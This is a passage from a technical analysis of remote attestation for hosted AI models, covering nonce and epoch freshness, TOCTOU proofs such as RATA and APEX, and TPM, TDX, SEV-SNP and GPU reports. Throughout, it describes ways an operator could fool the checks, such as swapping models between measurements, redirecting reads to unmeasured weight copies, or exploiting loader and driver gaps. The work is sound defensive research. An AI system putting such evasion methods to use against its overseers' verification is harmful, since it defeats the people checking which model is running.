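In a third method, a distributor regularly broadcasts a value, called an epoch identifier (epoch ID), to attesters and verifiers. The attester includes the latest ID in its evidence, and the verifier accepts the evidence if that ID is still current. Because all attesters can use the same ID, the verifier needs to store only a few recent ones, however many machines it checks.

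*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, defines formats for these broadcasts, including signed times, opaque values and rising counters, and calls the distributor an "Epoch Bell". Since a broadcast does not reach everyone at once, the old and new IDs circulate together for a while, and a verifier usually has to accept both. With 60-second epochs and two accepted IDs, evidence can be 120 seconds old, or 500 times the bound in the worked timeline. Shorter epochs reduce this age only up to a point, because if some machines receive each ID two seconds late, the verifier must accept IDs that are at least two seconds old, however frequent the broadcasts.

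Birkholz and colleagues warn that too long a window lets an attester create evidence while it is in a good state and send it later, and that too short a window excludes distant machines. In the payment example, the operator could not sign in advance because the report data contains the output commitment. But the epoch ID was already public before the verifier received C, so it no longer proves that signing came after the commitment. The verifier could require the first ID issued after time 0, but the output would then have to wait for up to a minute.

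An attacker who can alter the broadcasts could keep all participants in one epoch indefinitely. Authenticating the broadcasts prevents this, and a connection that detects missing or reordered messages can handle those too. Birkholz and colleagues say that such a connection does not stop a delay attack, in which the attacker holds back the next ID on its way to the verifier. If the attester is compromised during the delay, the verifier still accepts evidence from the earlier epoch as fresh. With a nonce, delaying a message only increases time(RG) − time(NS), so the evidence fails the check sooner.

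| | Nonce | Timestamp | Epoch ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks that must be right | The verifier's | The verifier's and the attester's | The distributor's |
| Extra messages | One round trip per challenge | None | One broadcast per epoch |
| What the verifier stores | Every open nonce | Nothing for dating | A few recent IDs |
| Greatest age that can pass | The threshold | The threshold plus clock skew | The accepted window plus delivery delay |
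| Effect of a delay attack | Evidence looks older | Evidence looks older | Old evidence can look current |

The distributor is another party to trust, because anyone who steals its signing key can issue markers that look fresh. In the April revision of the draft on interaction models, Birkholz and colleagues recommend regular audits and several distributors in different places.

Nonces seem the best choice for a single payment because they tightly bound the age of the evidence. A signed time from an independent distributor could still help an auditor who examines the payment a year later, since the auditor did not create N2 and cannot tell when the verifier sent it. Birkholz and colleagues describe putting both the verifier's nonce and an epoch marker in the same evidence. The verifier could then use the nonce, and the auditor could use the marker to establish the earliest possible signing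 time.

### Storing and reusing nonces

The formula for the age of the evidence works only if the verifier knows when it first sent the nonce. If it sends the same nonce at 9:00 and again at 9:30, a reply that arrives just after 9:30 could be half an hour old. The formula also fails if the nonce is predictable, because the operator could sign the evidence before the verifier sends the nonce.

*Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus et al., 2026) sets rules for a related case, in which a device asks a certificate authority for a nonce before applying for a certificate. Each nonce must contain at least 64 bits of randomness, and the authority must never reuse one. The authority can also limit how long the nonce is valid, and the draft's examples use 600 seconds. That limit may suit a device that first has to generate a key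 pair. A verifier that applied it to the payment would accept evidence up to 600 seconds old, which is 2,500 times the 240 ms in the timeline.

A long validity period also makes the verifier easier to overload. Tschofenig and colleagues warn that an attacker can request many nonces and never answer, filling the verifier's memory with open challenges. For a late challenge, each entry needs about 72 bytes: 32 for the nonce, 32 for the commitment and 8 for the time. At 10,000 unanswered challenges a second, the entries take up 432 megabytes if the validity period is ten minutes, and less than one megabyte if it is one second. The draft recommends short lifetimes and limits on the number of open nonces and the rate of requests.

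The verifier can also avoid storing nonces. *Epoch Markers* defines an "epoclet", a token of 44 to 64 bytes that contains the time and an authentication tag made with a secret key. Any server that holds the key can check a token issued by another. The time is in whole seconds, which can add up to a second to the age bound. An epoclet contains no output commitment, so it does not show that the verifier had C when it issued it. A verifier could solve this by building its nonce from the time and a tag computed over both the time and C. The payment system would still need its record of used approvals.

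### Cached claims and expired results

Caching saves work, particularly if taking a measurement or signing it is resource-intensive. RFC 9334 makes the signer responsible for ensuring that stored values are still fresh when it signs them. For a hosted model, the signer is on the operator's machine, so the verifier depends on the approved code to ensure that they are fresh.

If the approved code responds to a nonce by replacing its stored claims with new ones, as the draft on interaction models by Birkholz and colleagues allows, VG also comes after NS. The measured value is then at most time(RG) − time(NS) old, or 240 ms in the timeline, so the verifier no longer needs the attester's report of the value's age. It does need assurance that the code takes a new measurement rather than copying an old one into a new claim.

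The draft also allows the attester to receive a nonce before a reboot and include it in evidence collected afterwards, so that even the boot measurements would be recent. This is useless for a late challenge because the reboot would erase the working memory that produced the payment instruction, and the new measurements would describe the restarted machine.

The verifier's result can also go stale. Between the appraisal and the payment, the machine's state may change, or the verifier may withdraw a reference value after someone finds a flaw in the approved software. A result can therefore contain an expiry time, which RFC 9334 calls RX. If the relying party's clock is synchronised with the verifier's, the relying party checks that it is acting before RX. Otherwise, the verifier can send a lifetime, time(RX) − time(RG), which the relying party measures on its own clock.

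In the background-check model, the relying party starts timing the result's lifetime when it forwards the evidence to the verifier, slightly before the result exists, so the result can only expire early. In RFC 9334's nonce-based example of the passport model, the attester keeps the result and presents it later in response to the relying party's own nonce. The expiry check starts counting when the relying party sends that nonce, so it leaves out the time the attester has already held the result. With a ten-minute lifetime, a result that the attester had held for eight minutes could pass this check for nearly ten more. RFC 9334's separate freshness check includes the holding time, as reported by the attester, so a relying party should apply both checks.

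In the payment example, the result applies to a single commitment, so nobody needs to cache it. Its lifetime needs to cover only the 15 ms between appraisal and release, plus a margin for delays.

### Choosing a threshold

RFC 9334 leaves the threshold to the verifier's policy. A practical way to start is to time legitimate replies under normal load, from sending the nonce to completing the appraisal. This includes both network trips, any queue for the signing hardware, the signing and the verifier's checks. If 999 out of 1,000 legitimate replies finish within 600 ms, a 600 ms threshold will wrongly reject one in a thousand. A threshold set at the median time, say 240 ms, would reject about half of them.

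After a rejection, the verifier can try again with a new nonce. If delays are independent, an honest operator will fail twice in a row about once in a million cases. But each new nonce restarts the calculation of the evidence's age, so an operator could fail on purpose to gain time. The verifier should also limit the total time since it received the commitment, because a new nonce does not restart that measurement. With two attempts of 600 ms each, a total limit of about 1.3 seconds would leave about 100 ms for sending the second nonce.

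A very short threshold does not by itself prevent an operator from swapping models before a new measurement, because the operator decides when to send the commitment. It can generate the text with a smaller model, load the approved one, and only then commit. Reading a 140-gigabyte model from storage at 10 gigabytes a second takes 14 seconds, far longer than 600 ms, but the loading finishes before the commitment is sent. A limit on the time since N1 would make this harder, although a smaller model usually writes faster, which offsets some of the loading time. An operator with enough memory can avoid the delay by keeping both models loaded.

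A shorter threshold also cannot make an old measurement recent, because the verifier controls only the first bracket in the recency formula. If a faster connection cut the exchange in the timeline from 240 ms to 24 ms, the bound on the launch measurement's age would fall only from 777,600,240 ms to 777,600,024 ms. The verifier could apply a one-second limit to the whole sum, but it would reject every launch measurement more than a second old, and the machine could pass only by measuring again.

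An old measurement can still be correct. The hash of code in read-only memory stays correct for as long as nobody can replace that memory, but the hash of an adapter that the server can swap between requests may be out of date within seconds. The company could therefore set one short age limit for the evidence, based on reply times, and a separate limit for each measured value. It might accept a nine-day-old boot measurement if the hardware prevents later changes to that code, but require the runtime to measure the adapter after receiving N1 and again after receiving N2.

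## What formal proofs say about the time between measurement and execution

Even if the adapter's measurements after N1 and N2 match, the operator could have used a cheaper adapter in between. The check-to-use gap is the time between measuring a state and the execution that the measurement is used to prove. Security researchers call the risk that the state changes during this gap the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Because a late challenge comes after the execution, the verifier needs to know how long the measured state had already been in place.

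De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* how much of a microcontroller's time it would take to measure often enough to catch every temporary change. The pause between measurements must be shorter than the fastest attack. If an attack takes a million processor cycles and measuring 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million, the device can spend at most 1/(1 + 3.6), or 21.7%, of its time on its real work. Random timing does not help, because the longest possible pause must still be shorter than the attack.

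A model server would do worse. Suppose it could hash 140 gigabytes of weights in 1.4 seconds, and an operator with two models in memory could switch between them in 10 milliseconds. If the server had to rehash the weights often enough to rule out a switch, less than 1% of its time would remain for inference.

### The security game

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon define what a solution must achieve as a game between a challenger, who plays the verifier, and an adversary. AR(t) is the content of the attested memory at time t, and M is the content the verifier expects.

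1. The challenger chooses a time t0.
2. The adversary gets full control of the device's software and may call the attestation function at will.
3. At a later time, t_att, the adversary receives a random challenge.
4. The adversary wins if it produces a response that the verifier accepts as proof of M, although AR(t) ≠ M at some time t between t0 and t_att.

A scheme is TOCTOU-secure if every adversary with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning, meaning the chance shrinks extremely fast as the key and the challenge get longer.

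Ordinary attestation loses this game, as the sensor example shows: the adversary only has to restore M before calling the attestation function honestly.

In the payment example, the company could set t0 to −12,000 ms, the moment it sent its request. A valid response under a TOCTOU-secure scheme would then show that the attested memory had the approved content throughout the generation.

### RATA: hardware that records the last change

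RATA, the solution in the same paper, adds a small circuit that watches the processor's memory signals. It also watches direct memory access (DMA), through which other hardware can write to memory without involving the processor. On a chip with a trustworthy clock, it works like this:

- Whenever anything writes to the attested memory, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved field, the latest modification time (LMT).
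- Software cannot change the LMT. If it tries, the circuit resets the chip.
- The LMT lies inside the attested memory, so the MAC in the response covers it.

The verifier accepts the response if the MAC matches the expected content and the LMT is earlier than t0. If an operator restored the approved content 100 ms before the commitment, the LMT would be −100 ms, well after t0, and the verifier would reject the response. Malware cannot erase itself unnoticed, because erasing is a write and updates the LMT. Reprogramming the chip through a cable requires a restart, which also updates the LMT.

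Many microcontrollers have no such clock, so another version of RATA stores a challenge instead of a time. After a modification, the circuit copies the verifier's next challenge into the LMT and leaves it there until the memory changes again. If the verifier gets a valid reply to N1 before the generation, and the reply to N2 afterwards contains the same LMT, then nothing wrote to the attested memory in between.

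The chip must check that each challenge comes from the verifier. Otherwise, malware could alter the memory and then submit an old challenge, which would restore the LMT's old value.

RATA also makes attestation faster. Ordinary attestation computes a MAC over the whole memory, which takes time proportional to the memory's size. With RATA, a verifier that already has one full measurement only needs to check that nothing has changed since, so the chip can compute the MAC over the LMT alone, which is 32 bytes however large the memory is. On the prototype, this took about a tenth of the time needed for 4 kilobytes of memory, and the saving grows with memory size. After any modification, the chip has to measure everything again. For 140 gigabytes of unchanged weights, the data to authenticate would shrink by a factor of more than four billion, so a similar circuit would be very attractive on an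 AI server.

### What the RATA proof covers

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon wrote the circuit's rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule that protects the LMT is

G{Mod_Mem(LMT) → reset}.

It means that a write to the LMT always triggers a reset. A program called a model checker then tested the rules against every state the circuit can reach, which took less than a second on a desktop computer.

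A written proof shows that, if the circuit obeys its rules, anyone who could win the security game against RATA could also defeat VRASED, the attestation design that RATA builds on. Defeating VRASED would require forging a MAC. The proof assumes that the processor works as specified, and it excludes attackers who tamper with the hardware or physically extract the key.

RATA's theorems hold only if VRASED is secure. *Cerisier* (2026), a paper on reasoning about attested programs, reports that Bognar and colleagues later found various errors in the way VRASED's designers verified it. These errors do not necessarily make RATA insecure, but anyone who wants to rely on its theorems would first need to check whether the errors affect them.

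### APEX: proof that the code ran

RATA can show that the approved program has been in memory since t0, but not that the program ran or that it produced the output. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a design first called VAPE and later renamed APEX. This design is the closest formal model of attestation after an output, because the device runs the program first and then attests the program and its result together. An earlier design, SMART, attested the code and then jumped to its first instruction, which showed only that execution had begun.

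Their security game starts when the verifier asks for a program to run and sends a challenge, and ends when the verifier receives an output and a proof. The adversary again controls all the software. It wins if the verifier accepts the proof even though the program did not run from beginning to end within that period, or did not produce that output.

APEX attests three regions of memory:

- the executable region (ER), which contains the program's code
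- the output region (OR), where the program writes its result
- the metadata, which consists of the boundaries of ER and OR, the challenge, and a one-bit flag called EXEC.

The proof is

H = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), ER, OR, metadata).

HMAC is a MAC built from a hash function, and KDF derives a one-time key from the device's secret key K and the challenge. The verifier computes the same function over the code it expects, the output it received, and metadata in which EXEC is 1.

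Only the hardware can change the EXEC flag. It sets the flag to 1 when the processor reaches the first instruction in ER, and resets it to 0 if any event in the following table happens before attestation is complete. The flag then stays at 0 until the program starts again from its first instruction.

| Event that clears EXEC | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Something writes to the code | Run different code, then put the approved code back |
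| The processor enters the code after its first instruction or leaves before its last | Run only the convenient part |
| An interrupt occurs while the code is running | Change intermediate results, or resume at another instruction |
| DMA is active while the code is running | Change the data the program is working on |
| Anything except the program writes to the output region | Replace the output |
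| Something writes to the metadata | Point the proof at other code, or pass off an old run as new |
| The chip resets | Present an unfinished run as complete |

The rule against writing to the code closes the gap between measuring the code and running it. The device measures the code after it has run, and the flag shows whether the code has changed since the run began.

The rule about the metadata, however, conflicts with a late challenge. In APEX, the challenge must be in place before the program starts. Otherwise, malware could run the program once, leave EXEC at 1, wait for a new challenge, and answer it with the old output. In the payment example, N1 could serve as the APEX challenge, but writing N2 into the metadata after the output is complete would clear the flag. A designer could perhaps leave N1 in the metadata and use N2 only to derive the one-time key. In the resulting proof, N1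 would date the execution and N2 would date the signing. This looks workable, but the published formal proof does not cover it.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues tested the design on a fire sensor with an 8 MHz processor. One function reads the temperature and humidity, and another sounds a buzzer. Adapting existing sensor software took about 30 extra lines of code. The program runs at its normal speed, and computing the proof takes about 0.9 seconds if the code and output fill all 8 kilobytes of program memory.

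APEX proves that particular code ran, even if the code is faulty. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that APEX does not, by default, protect against control-flow attacks, in which a malicious input exploits a bug to make approved code run in an order its programmer never intended. Tiny-CFA builds on APEX to report the path the program took. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon also combined RATA with both designs, so that a device running the same program repeatedly does not have to measure its code again for every proof.

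### The order of measurements in a layered system

Unlike a sensor with one program, a server has layers of software, some of which measure others. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) studies how the order of these measurements matters when an attacker can corrupt and repair parts of the system at any time.

In Rowe's example, a computer must pass a virus scan before it can join a company network. One component measures the virus checker, and another measures the operating system kernel, on which the checker depends. If the computer already has malware, the attacker has to corrupt the checker or the kernel to get a clean scan. If the system measures both before the scan, the attacker must corrupt one of them in the short time between its measurement and the scan. But if the system measures the checker after the scan, the attacker could have corrupted it weeks earlier and only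 has to restore it between the scan and the measurement. Rowe suggests that restoring a component quickly may be easier than corrupting it quickly.

He proves a general version of this, which he calls the "recent or deep" theorem. A measurement depends on the component that takes it and on whatever that component needs to run properly. Suppose the system has measured all of these first, every result looks good, and yet the target was corrupt when the system measured it. Then the attacker must have done one of two things:

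- corrupted one of those dependencies after its own measurement (a recent corruption)
- corrupted something a further level down (a deep corruption).

Deeper components usually have better protection, so both should be difficult. The theorem assumes that an intact measurer running in an intact environment always detects a corrupt target. Rowe admits that real measurements are less reliable and describes his results as the strongest conclusions one can expect from any measurement system.

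The theorem concerns a target that is corrupt when it is measured, so it does not apply directly to an operator who has already restored the model. But the virus scan has a close counterpart in AI inference, with the runtime as the virus checker and its record of having generated the text as the scan result. Measuring the runtime only after the output is the weaker order, because the operator can corrupt the runtime well in advance and only has to repair it before the measurement. If the system also measures the runtime and the layers below it after N1 but before the generation starts, a false record requires a corruption within those 12 seconds or a deeper attack. This is a good reason to combine a late challenge with an early measurement.

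The verifier also needs evidence of the order in which the measurements were taken. Rowe shows that a Trusted Platform Module can easily fail to provide it. If all the components record their measurements in one register, a corrupt virus checker can write all the expected values itself. Separate registers with restricted access prevent this, but a single quote over them does not show which one changed first. Rowe therefore nests the quotes, so that each layer records the quote from the layer below before adding its own measurement.

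Even then, a component could measure early and record the result late. Rowe therefore has to assume that intact components record only their latest measurement, and that they measure again whenever a layer below them does. He acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce on an ordinary operating system.

Evidence can also change on its way to the verifier. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) gives algorithms that find every point where an attacker inside the system could alter a measurement before the verifier sees it, and a procedure for rewriting an attestation protocol to leave as few of these points as possible. On an AI server, one such point might be the handoff between the program that hashes the weights and the program that submits the hash for signing.

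### How much of this applies to an AI server

The chips in the RATA and APEX proofs have one processor core and usually no operating system. RATA's circuit can detect every write because all writes pass through a few signals. A model server has many processor cores, several GPUs with their own memory, and network hardware that also writes to memory. A comparable monitor would have to cover all of these, and only the manufacturers could build it in.

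APEX would work even less well on an inference server. It follows a single program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction, but an NVIDIA GPU runs thousands of threads at once, in groups of 32 called warps (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, *WarpGuard*, 2026). APEX also clears its EXEC flag at any interrupt or DMA transfer during execution. An inference server constantly needs both to receive requests and move data to and from its GPUs, so the flag would almost never be 1.

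RATA does not monitor data memory because its microcontrollers cannot execute code stored there. That reasoning fails on NVIDIA GPUs, where data can run as code because no setting marks an area of memory as non-executable. More importantly, the weights are data, so RATA's approach would not cover them. A designer could extend the monitored area to include the weights, but would have to leave out the attention cache, because its latest modification would always be a few milliseconds old. If the server swaps adapters between requests, the verifier would also need a way to tell permitted changes from forbidden ones.

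The weights cause a similar problem for APEX. According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), APEX requires that only the program change data memory during execution. But the basic proof covers only the code, output and metadata, so it could still be valid if someone put the wrong weights in data memory before the program started.

Even a perfect record of changes to the approved weights would not show that the model had used them. A microcontroller executes its program directly from the memory that the verifier checks, and the check covers all of that memory, so there is no unchecked memory from which to run a second copy. A server can hold several models, and its virtual memory translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations. An operator could therefore leave the approved weights untouched while directing the inference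 program to a copy elsewhere that is cheaper to run. The modification time of the approved weights would be correct but would not reveal the switch. To rule this out, the verifier also needs evidence of which memory the program read.

Excluding physical attacks is also harder to accept for a hosted model than for a sensor. A sensor's owner is often the verifier and wants to detect malware that arrived over a network, but a hosted model's operator may be the adversary and has the machine in its own building.

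One result does suit large systems. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show that if each device reports the time since which its memory has been in an approved state, the whole group was in an approved state from the latest of those times until the verifier sent its first request. Suppose a model runs on eight machines, the most recent modification to any of them was 40 seconds before the commitment, and the verifier sent its first request 5 ms after the commitment. Then all eight were in an approved state throughout the 12 seconds of the payment example. But each machine would need something like RATA's circuit to report that time.

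### Recent work on larger systems

Complete verification quickly becomes difficult as hardware grows. Checking VRASED alone took 0.4 seconds, but checking it with APEX, which adds five variables, took about three minutes. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues warn that the work can grow exponentially. Later research such as *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) still deals with embedded devices.

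For server processors, researchers have so far proved narrower results. *Cerisier* cites work by Witharana and colleagues, who used model checking to verify some security properties of a model of Intel TDX, a technology that isolates whole virtual machines. *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that TDX has four measurement registers that can change at run time. Because these registers rely on software to update them, they cannot replace a hardware log of every write.

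According to *Cerisier*, none of the earlier proofs about such hardware can establish what an attested program and its clients will do when arbitrary hostile code runs beside them. *Cerisier* offers a logic for proving this, but it applies to a capability machine, a processor that attaches permissions to each memory pointer and checks them in hardware. Extending its results to a commercial server with GPUs would be a separate and much larger project.

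WarpGuard is more directly relevant to AI hardware, but it is a prototype without a formal security proof. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, say that existing GPU attestation checks code when it is loaded. WarpGuard instead follows execution on the CPU and GPU and compares the path taken with a map of permitted paths. Because the 32 threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction, WarpGuard can usually record one path per warp instead of one per thread.

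It also checks which GPU program each part of the main program launches, and with what settings. This detects when someone replaces one approved GPU program with another, such as one for a different model variant or precision, which measurements alone would miss. On a small NVIDIA board, the prototype detected attacks on the GPU code and on the link between the two processors, with moderate overhead on eight AI inference workloads.

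WarpGuard was designed for robots, where the threat is an outsider who exploits a bug in the application. It therefore assumes that the operating system, the GPU drivers and the software that collects the traces can be trusted. On a hosted service, the operator whom the company wants to check may control all of these. A fine-tuned substitute could also leave the same trace as the approved model, because two models with the same architecture but different weights would probably run the same GPU programs in the same order.

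## What a TPM, a confidential virtual machine and a GPU report about a running model

Commercial AI servers have no equivalent of RATA's circuit, so a verifier has to rely on reports that existing hardware can sign. Four formats cover most hosted models. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can sign a quote about the machine that contains it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP can each produce a report about a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's operator cannot read it. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential-computing mode produces its own report.

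In the payment example, the company wants every report to contain D or a value computed from D. D is the hash that combines the company's nonce with the request, the output commitment and the session key.

| | TPM 2.0 quote | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report | NVIDIA GPU report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chip | The quoting enclave, a protected program on the same host | AMD's security processor | The GPU |
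| Where the nonce goes | extraData | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA | The nonce in the request |
| Size of that field | One hash plus two bytes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Measured at launch | Whatever the boot software sends to the chip | The virtual machine's initial memory | The virtual machine's initial memory | Firmware, fuses and security settings |
| What software can add later | More measurements, in registers | More measurements, in four registers | Only the 64 bytes | Only the 32 bytes |

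### The TPM quote and register extension

A TPM 2.0 quote begins with a fixed four-byte marker showing that the chip generated the data. A properly configured attestation key cannot sign outside data that starts with this marker, so software cannot use the key to forge a quote. The rest of the quote contains the signing key's name, the caller's data, the chip's clock and restart counters, its firmware version, a list of selected registers, and a single hash over the contents of those registers. The field for the caller's data has room for one hash and a two-byte label, or 34 bytes on a chip whose largest hash is SHA-256, which is enough for a 32-byte D.

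The chip does not inspect the machine. Software computes a measurement and sends it to the chip, which combines it with the current value of a register:

new = H(old || measurement)

This operation is called extension. A register that starts at zero and receives measurements a and then b ends up with H(H(0 || a) || b). Receiving b first would give a different value. Working backwards from a hash is impractical, so software can only set a register to a particular value by sending the measurements that lead to it, in the right order. A 32-byte register can summarise any number of measurements, but the verifier needs a log of them to interpret it. The verifier repeats the extensions in the log and checks that the result matches the signed value.

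The TPM in a PC normally has 24 platform configuration registers. Software can reset two of them, numbers 16 and 23, at any time, so a measurement of a model's weights does not belong there. More fundamentally, a TPM does not encrypt the machine's memory, so an operator with full control of a server can let the approved software boot, obtain correct register values, and then change the running program.

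### Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

To obtain a TDX quote, software in the virtual machine passes its 64 bytes to the TDX module, Intel's code for managing confidential virtual machines. The module returns a report with a MAC that only the same processor can check. According to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026), the virtual machine then forwards the report to the quoting enclave, which signs it with a key that Intel's certificates cover and returns the finished quote.

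The launch measurement, a 48-byte field called MRTD, is a hash of the memory contents the host started the virtual machine with, usually only a few megabytes of virtual firmware. The firmware then hashes what it loads and records the hashes in four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which are extended in the same way as a TPM's registers. By convention, RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 and RTMR2 cover the boot loader, the kernel and what they load, and RTMR3 is free for applications. The quote also contains a debug flag, which the verifier must check because a host can read the memory of a virtual machine in debug mode.

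SEV-SNP has no runtime registers. Its report, as laid out in Debian's *abi.go*, a source file from a library for these reports, is 1,184 bytes long and includes 64 bytes of data supplied by the caller and a 48-byte launch measurement. AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, signs the report with either a key unique to that chip or a key that AMD issues to a cloud provider. If the provider's key is used, the certificate identifies the provider but not the individual chip.

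Software in a running virtual machine can request a new SEV-SNP report at any time with the SNP_GET_REPORT command, which is described in the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. Each report can contain a new D, but the launch measurement never changes. An operator who wants TPM registers can add a virtual TPM, a program that imitates a TPM chip from a more privileged layer of the virtual machine. The hardware report then has to contain a hash of the virtual TPM's public key so that the verifier knows which key to accept. If the service requests the hardware report only at boot, the verifier's fresh nonce appears only in the virtual TPM's quote.

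The SEV-SNP report includes a privilege level from 0 to 3, which is useful for a late challenge. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, also includes this field. Level 0 is the most privileged, and software cannot obtain a report marked with a more privileged level than its own. A designer could put the component that handles challenges at level 0 and everything else at less privileged levels. The verifier could then tell from a report marked level 0 that no ordinary program in the virtual machine had requested it, which a TDX quote does not show.

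The other field is HOST_DATA, 32 bytes that the host chooses before launch and cannot change afterwards. It could hold a hash of the approved weights. The hardware does not check the weights against this hash, so the software in the virtual machine has to check them and stop if they don't match. TDX has similar fields of 48 bytes.

In both systems, the measurements describe how the virtual machine started, and a person with legitimate access can change the machine later. Schambach and colleagues warn that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to manage programs, can open a shell with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. MRTD does not change, and the registers change only if a program records the intrusion. Schambach and colleagues respond by withholding secrets from a program until a kernel module has measured it. The prototype for confidential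 model serving in *OpenPcc* (2026) removes the shell, remote login and privileged accounts from the image. This seems the better protection for a late challenge, because it denies administrators the access they would need to swap the model.

### The GPU report

NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs produce their reports. Gu, Stephen and colleagues worked out much of the design in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) by studying patents and presentations and modifying the driver, the only open-source part. The manufacturer burns a unique identity key into each chip, and the GPU signs its reports with an attestation key derived from this identity. NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations differ on which of two internal processors creates the report, but Gu and colleagues conclude that this makes no difference to the user.

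The request and the reply follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware components. The verifier's software sends a 32-byte nonce, and the GPU signs its measurements together with that nonce. The request has no separate field for the caller's data, so to tie a GPU report to an output, a service has to use D, or a 32-byte hash of it, as the nonce.

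The verifier then checks the certificates and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. The result format in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has an entry for whether the nonce in the revocation reply matched. That nonce shows only that the revocation reply is recent, and a program that reads the result must not treat it as the company's nonce. Finally, the verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the firmware and driver versions named in the report and compares them one by one with the measurements in the report.

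NVIDIA's "driver" measurements are misleadingly named. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that GPU attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU measures its built-in firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. Attestation on the CPU side therefore has to cover the driver. This matters because the driver negotiates the encryption keys for all data passing between the virtual machine and the GPU.

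Reference values for a GPU can also change for harmless reasons. Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by blowing a fuse, and according to an NVIDIA advisory, this repair changes the measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the new values, so a correctly repaired GPU fails attestation.

The GPU's measurements don't cover the model. The weights, the adapters and the programs that multiply the matrices arrive in GPU memory after the firmware has started, and the report would be the same if that memory contained a different model or none.

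### A model file in a register

The weights can still appear in the evidence if software on the CPU side measures them. Suppose the payment company's provider uses TDX and extends RTMR3 with the hash of everything it loads into the model:

1. Nine days before the payment, the virtual machine starts. RTMR3 contains 48 zero bytes, which we can call R0.
2. The approved loader reads the 140-gigabyte weights file into protected memory and computes W = SHA-384(file). At two gigabytes a second, this takes 70 seconds.
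3. The loader extends the register, which now contains R1 = SHA-384(R0 || W).
4. The loader copies the weights from protected memory to the GPU over the encrypted connection.
5. On the morning of the payment, the server loads an adapter. It computes A = SHA-384(adapter file) and extends the register again, giving R2 = SHA-384(R1 || A).
6. The payment instruction is complete, and the verifier sends its nonce. The runtime computes D and requests a quote, which contains R2 and D.

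The verifier receives W and A in a log and recomputes R2 from them, starting from 48 zero bytes. If the result matches the quote and both hashes are on its list of reference values, the verifier can conclude that software in this virtual machine recorded the hash of the approved weights and then the hash of the approved adapter.

To answer the challenge in step 6, the hardware copies 48 bytes from a register, and nothing reads the 140 gigabytes again. If a fault in the inference program had let someone overwrite half of the weights in GPU memory on day five, R2 would be the same on day nine. A second quote a minute later would contain the same R2, with a new D and a new signature. Extension protects the record of what the loader measured, not the memory that the GPU is using.

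The example also depends on the loader. A malicious loader could extend the register with the approved W and then load a different file, so the verifier needs the earlier registers to show that the loader was the approved one. Even without malicious code, a loader that hashes the file on disk and then reads the disk again to fill the GPU can load the wrong model, because an operator who controls the disk can supply the approved file for the first read and a cheaper model for the second. Step 2 avoids this by keeping the copy that it hashed, which takes 140 gigabytes of protected memory.

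A Linux feature called dm-verity avoids the need for so much memory. It divides a disk into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and arranges their hashes in a tree. The system checks each block against the tree whenever it reads it from disk, so the operator cannot substitute a block between two reads. Only the hash at the top of the tree has to be in the measured configuration, for example on the kernel's command line. For 140 gigabytes, there are about 34 million blocks and the tree takes up roughly 1.1 gigabytes. dm-verity does not protect data after they leave the disk layer, so it too provides no evidence about GPU memory.

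Proposed designs sometimes skip these steps. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Bicakci describes a system, which he has not built, for public agencies that score research proposals with a language model. He says the CPU measures the inference program, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the "model weights (or a verifiable pointer to sealed weights)" before the evaluation begins, and concludes that a substituted model would produce a different measurement. On TDX or SEV-SNP, however, the CPU hashes only the initial memory, which would not normally include weights as large as a language model's. His conclusion holds if the initial memory contains software that checks the weights before using them, and an auditor would have to examine that software.

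### Adapters and new weights

Swapping an adapter or replacing the full weights on a running server changes a register only if the approved software records the change. If the update code doesn't extend a register, a provider could install a new version of the model at noon, and a quote at one o'clock would still show only the morning's weights.

Recording every change creates a different problem, which is the length of the log. A register only accumulates, so the server has to add another entry when it unloads an adapter, and the verifier has to replay the log from the start to find out which adapter is active. At one swap a second and 48 bytes per entry, the log reaches 777,600 entries, or 37 megabytes, after nine days. Every verifier has to process all of it for every output.

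For a late challenge, it seems more practical to record the full weights in a register and put the adapter in D. The runtime can include the hash of the adapter it used for the payment instruction, along with the request hash and the output commitment. The verifier then gets the one adapter hash it needs, and nobody has to replay a log. Putting the adapter in D works equally well on SEV-SNP, which has no registers. The adapter hash is only as reliable as the runtime, because the runtime selects which hash to include.

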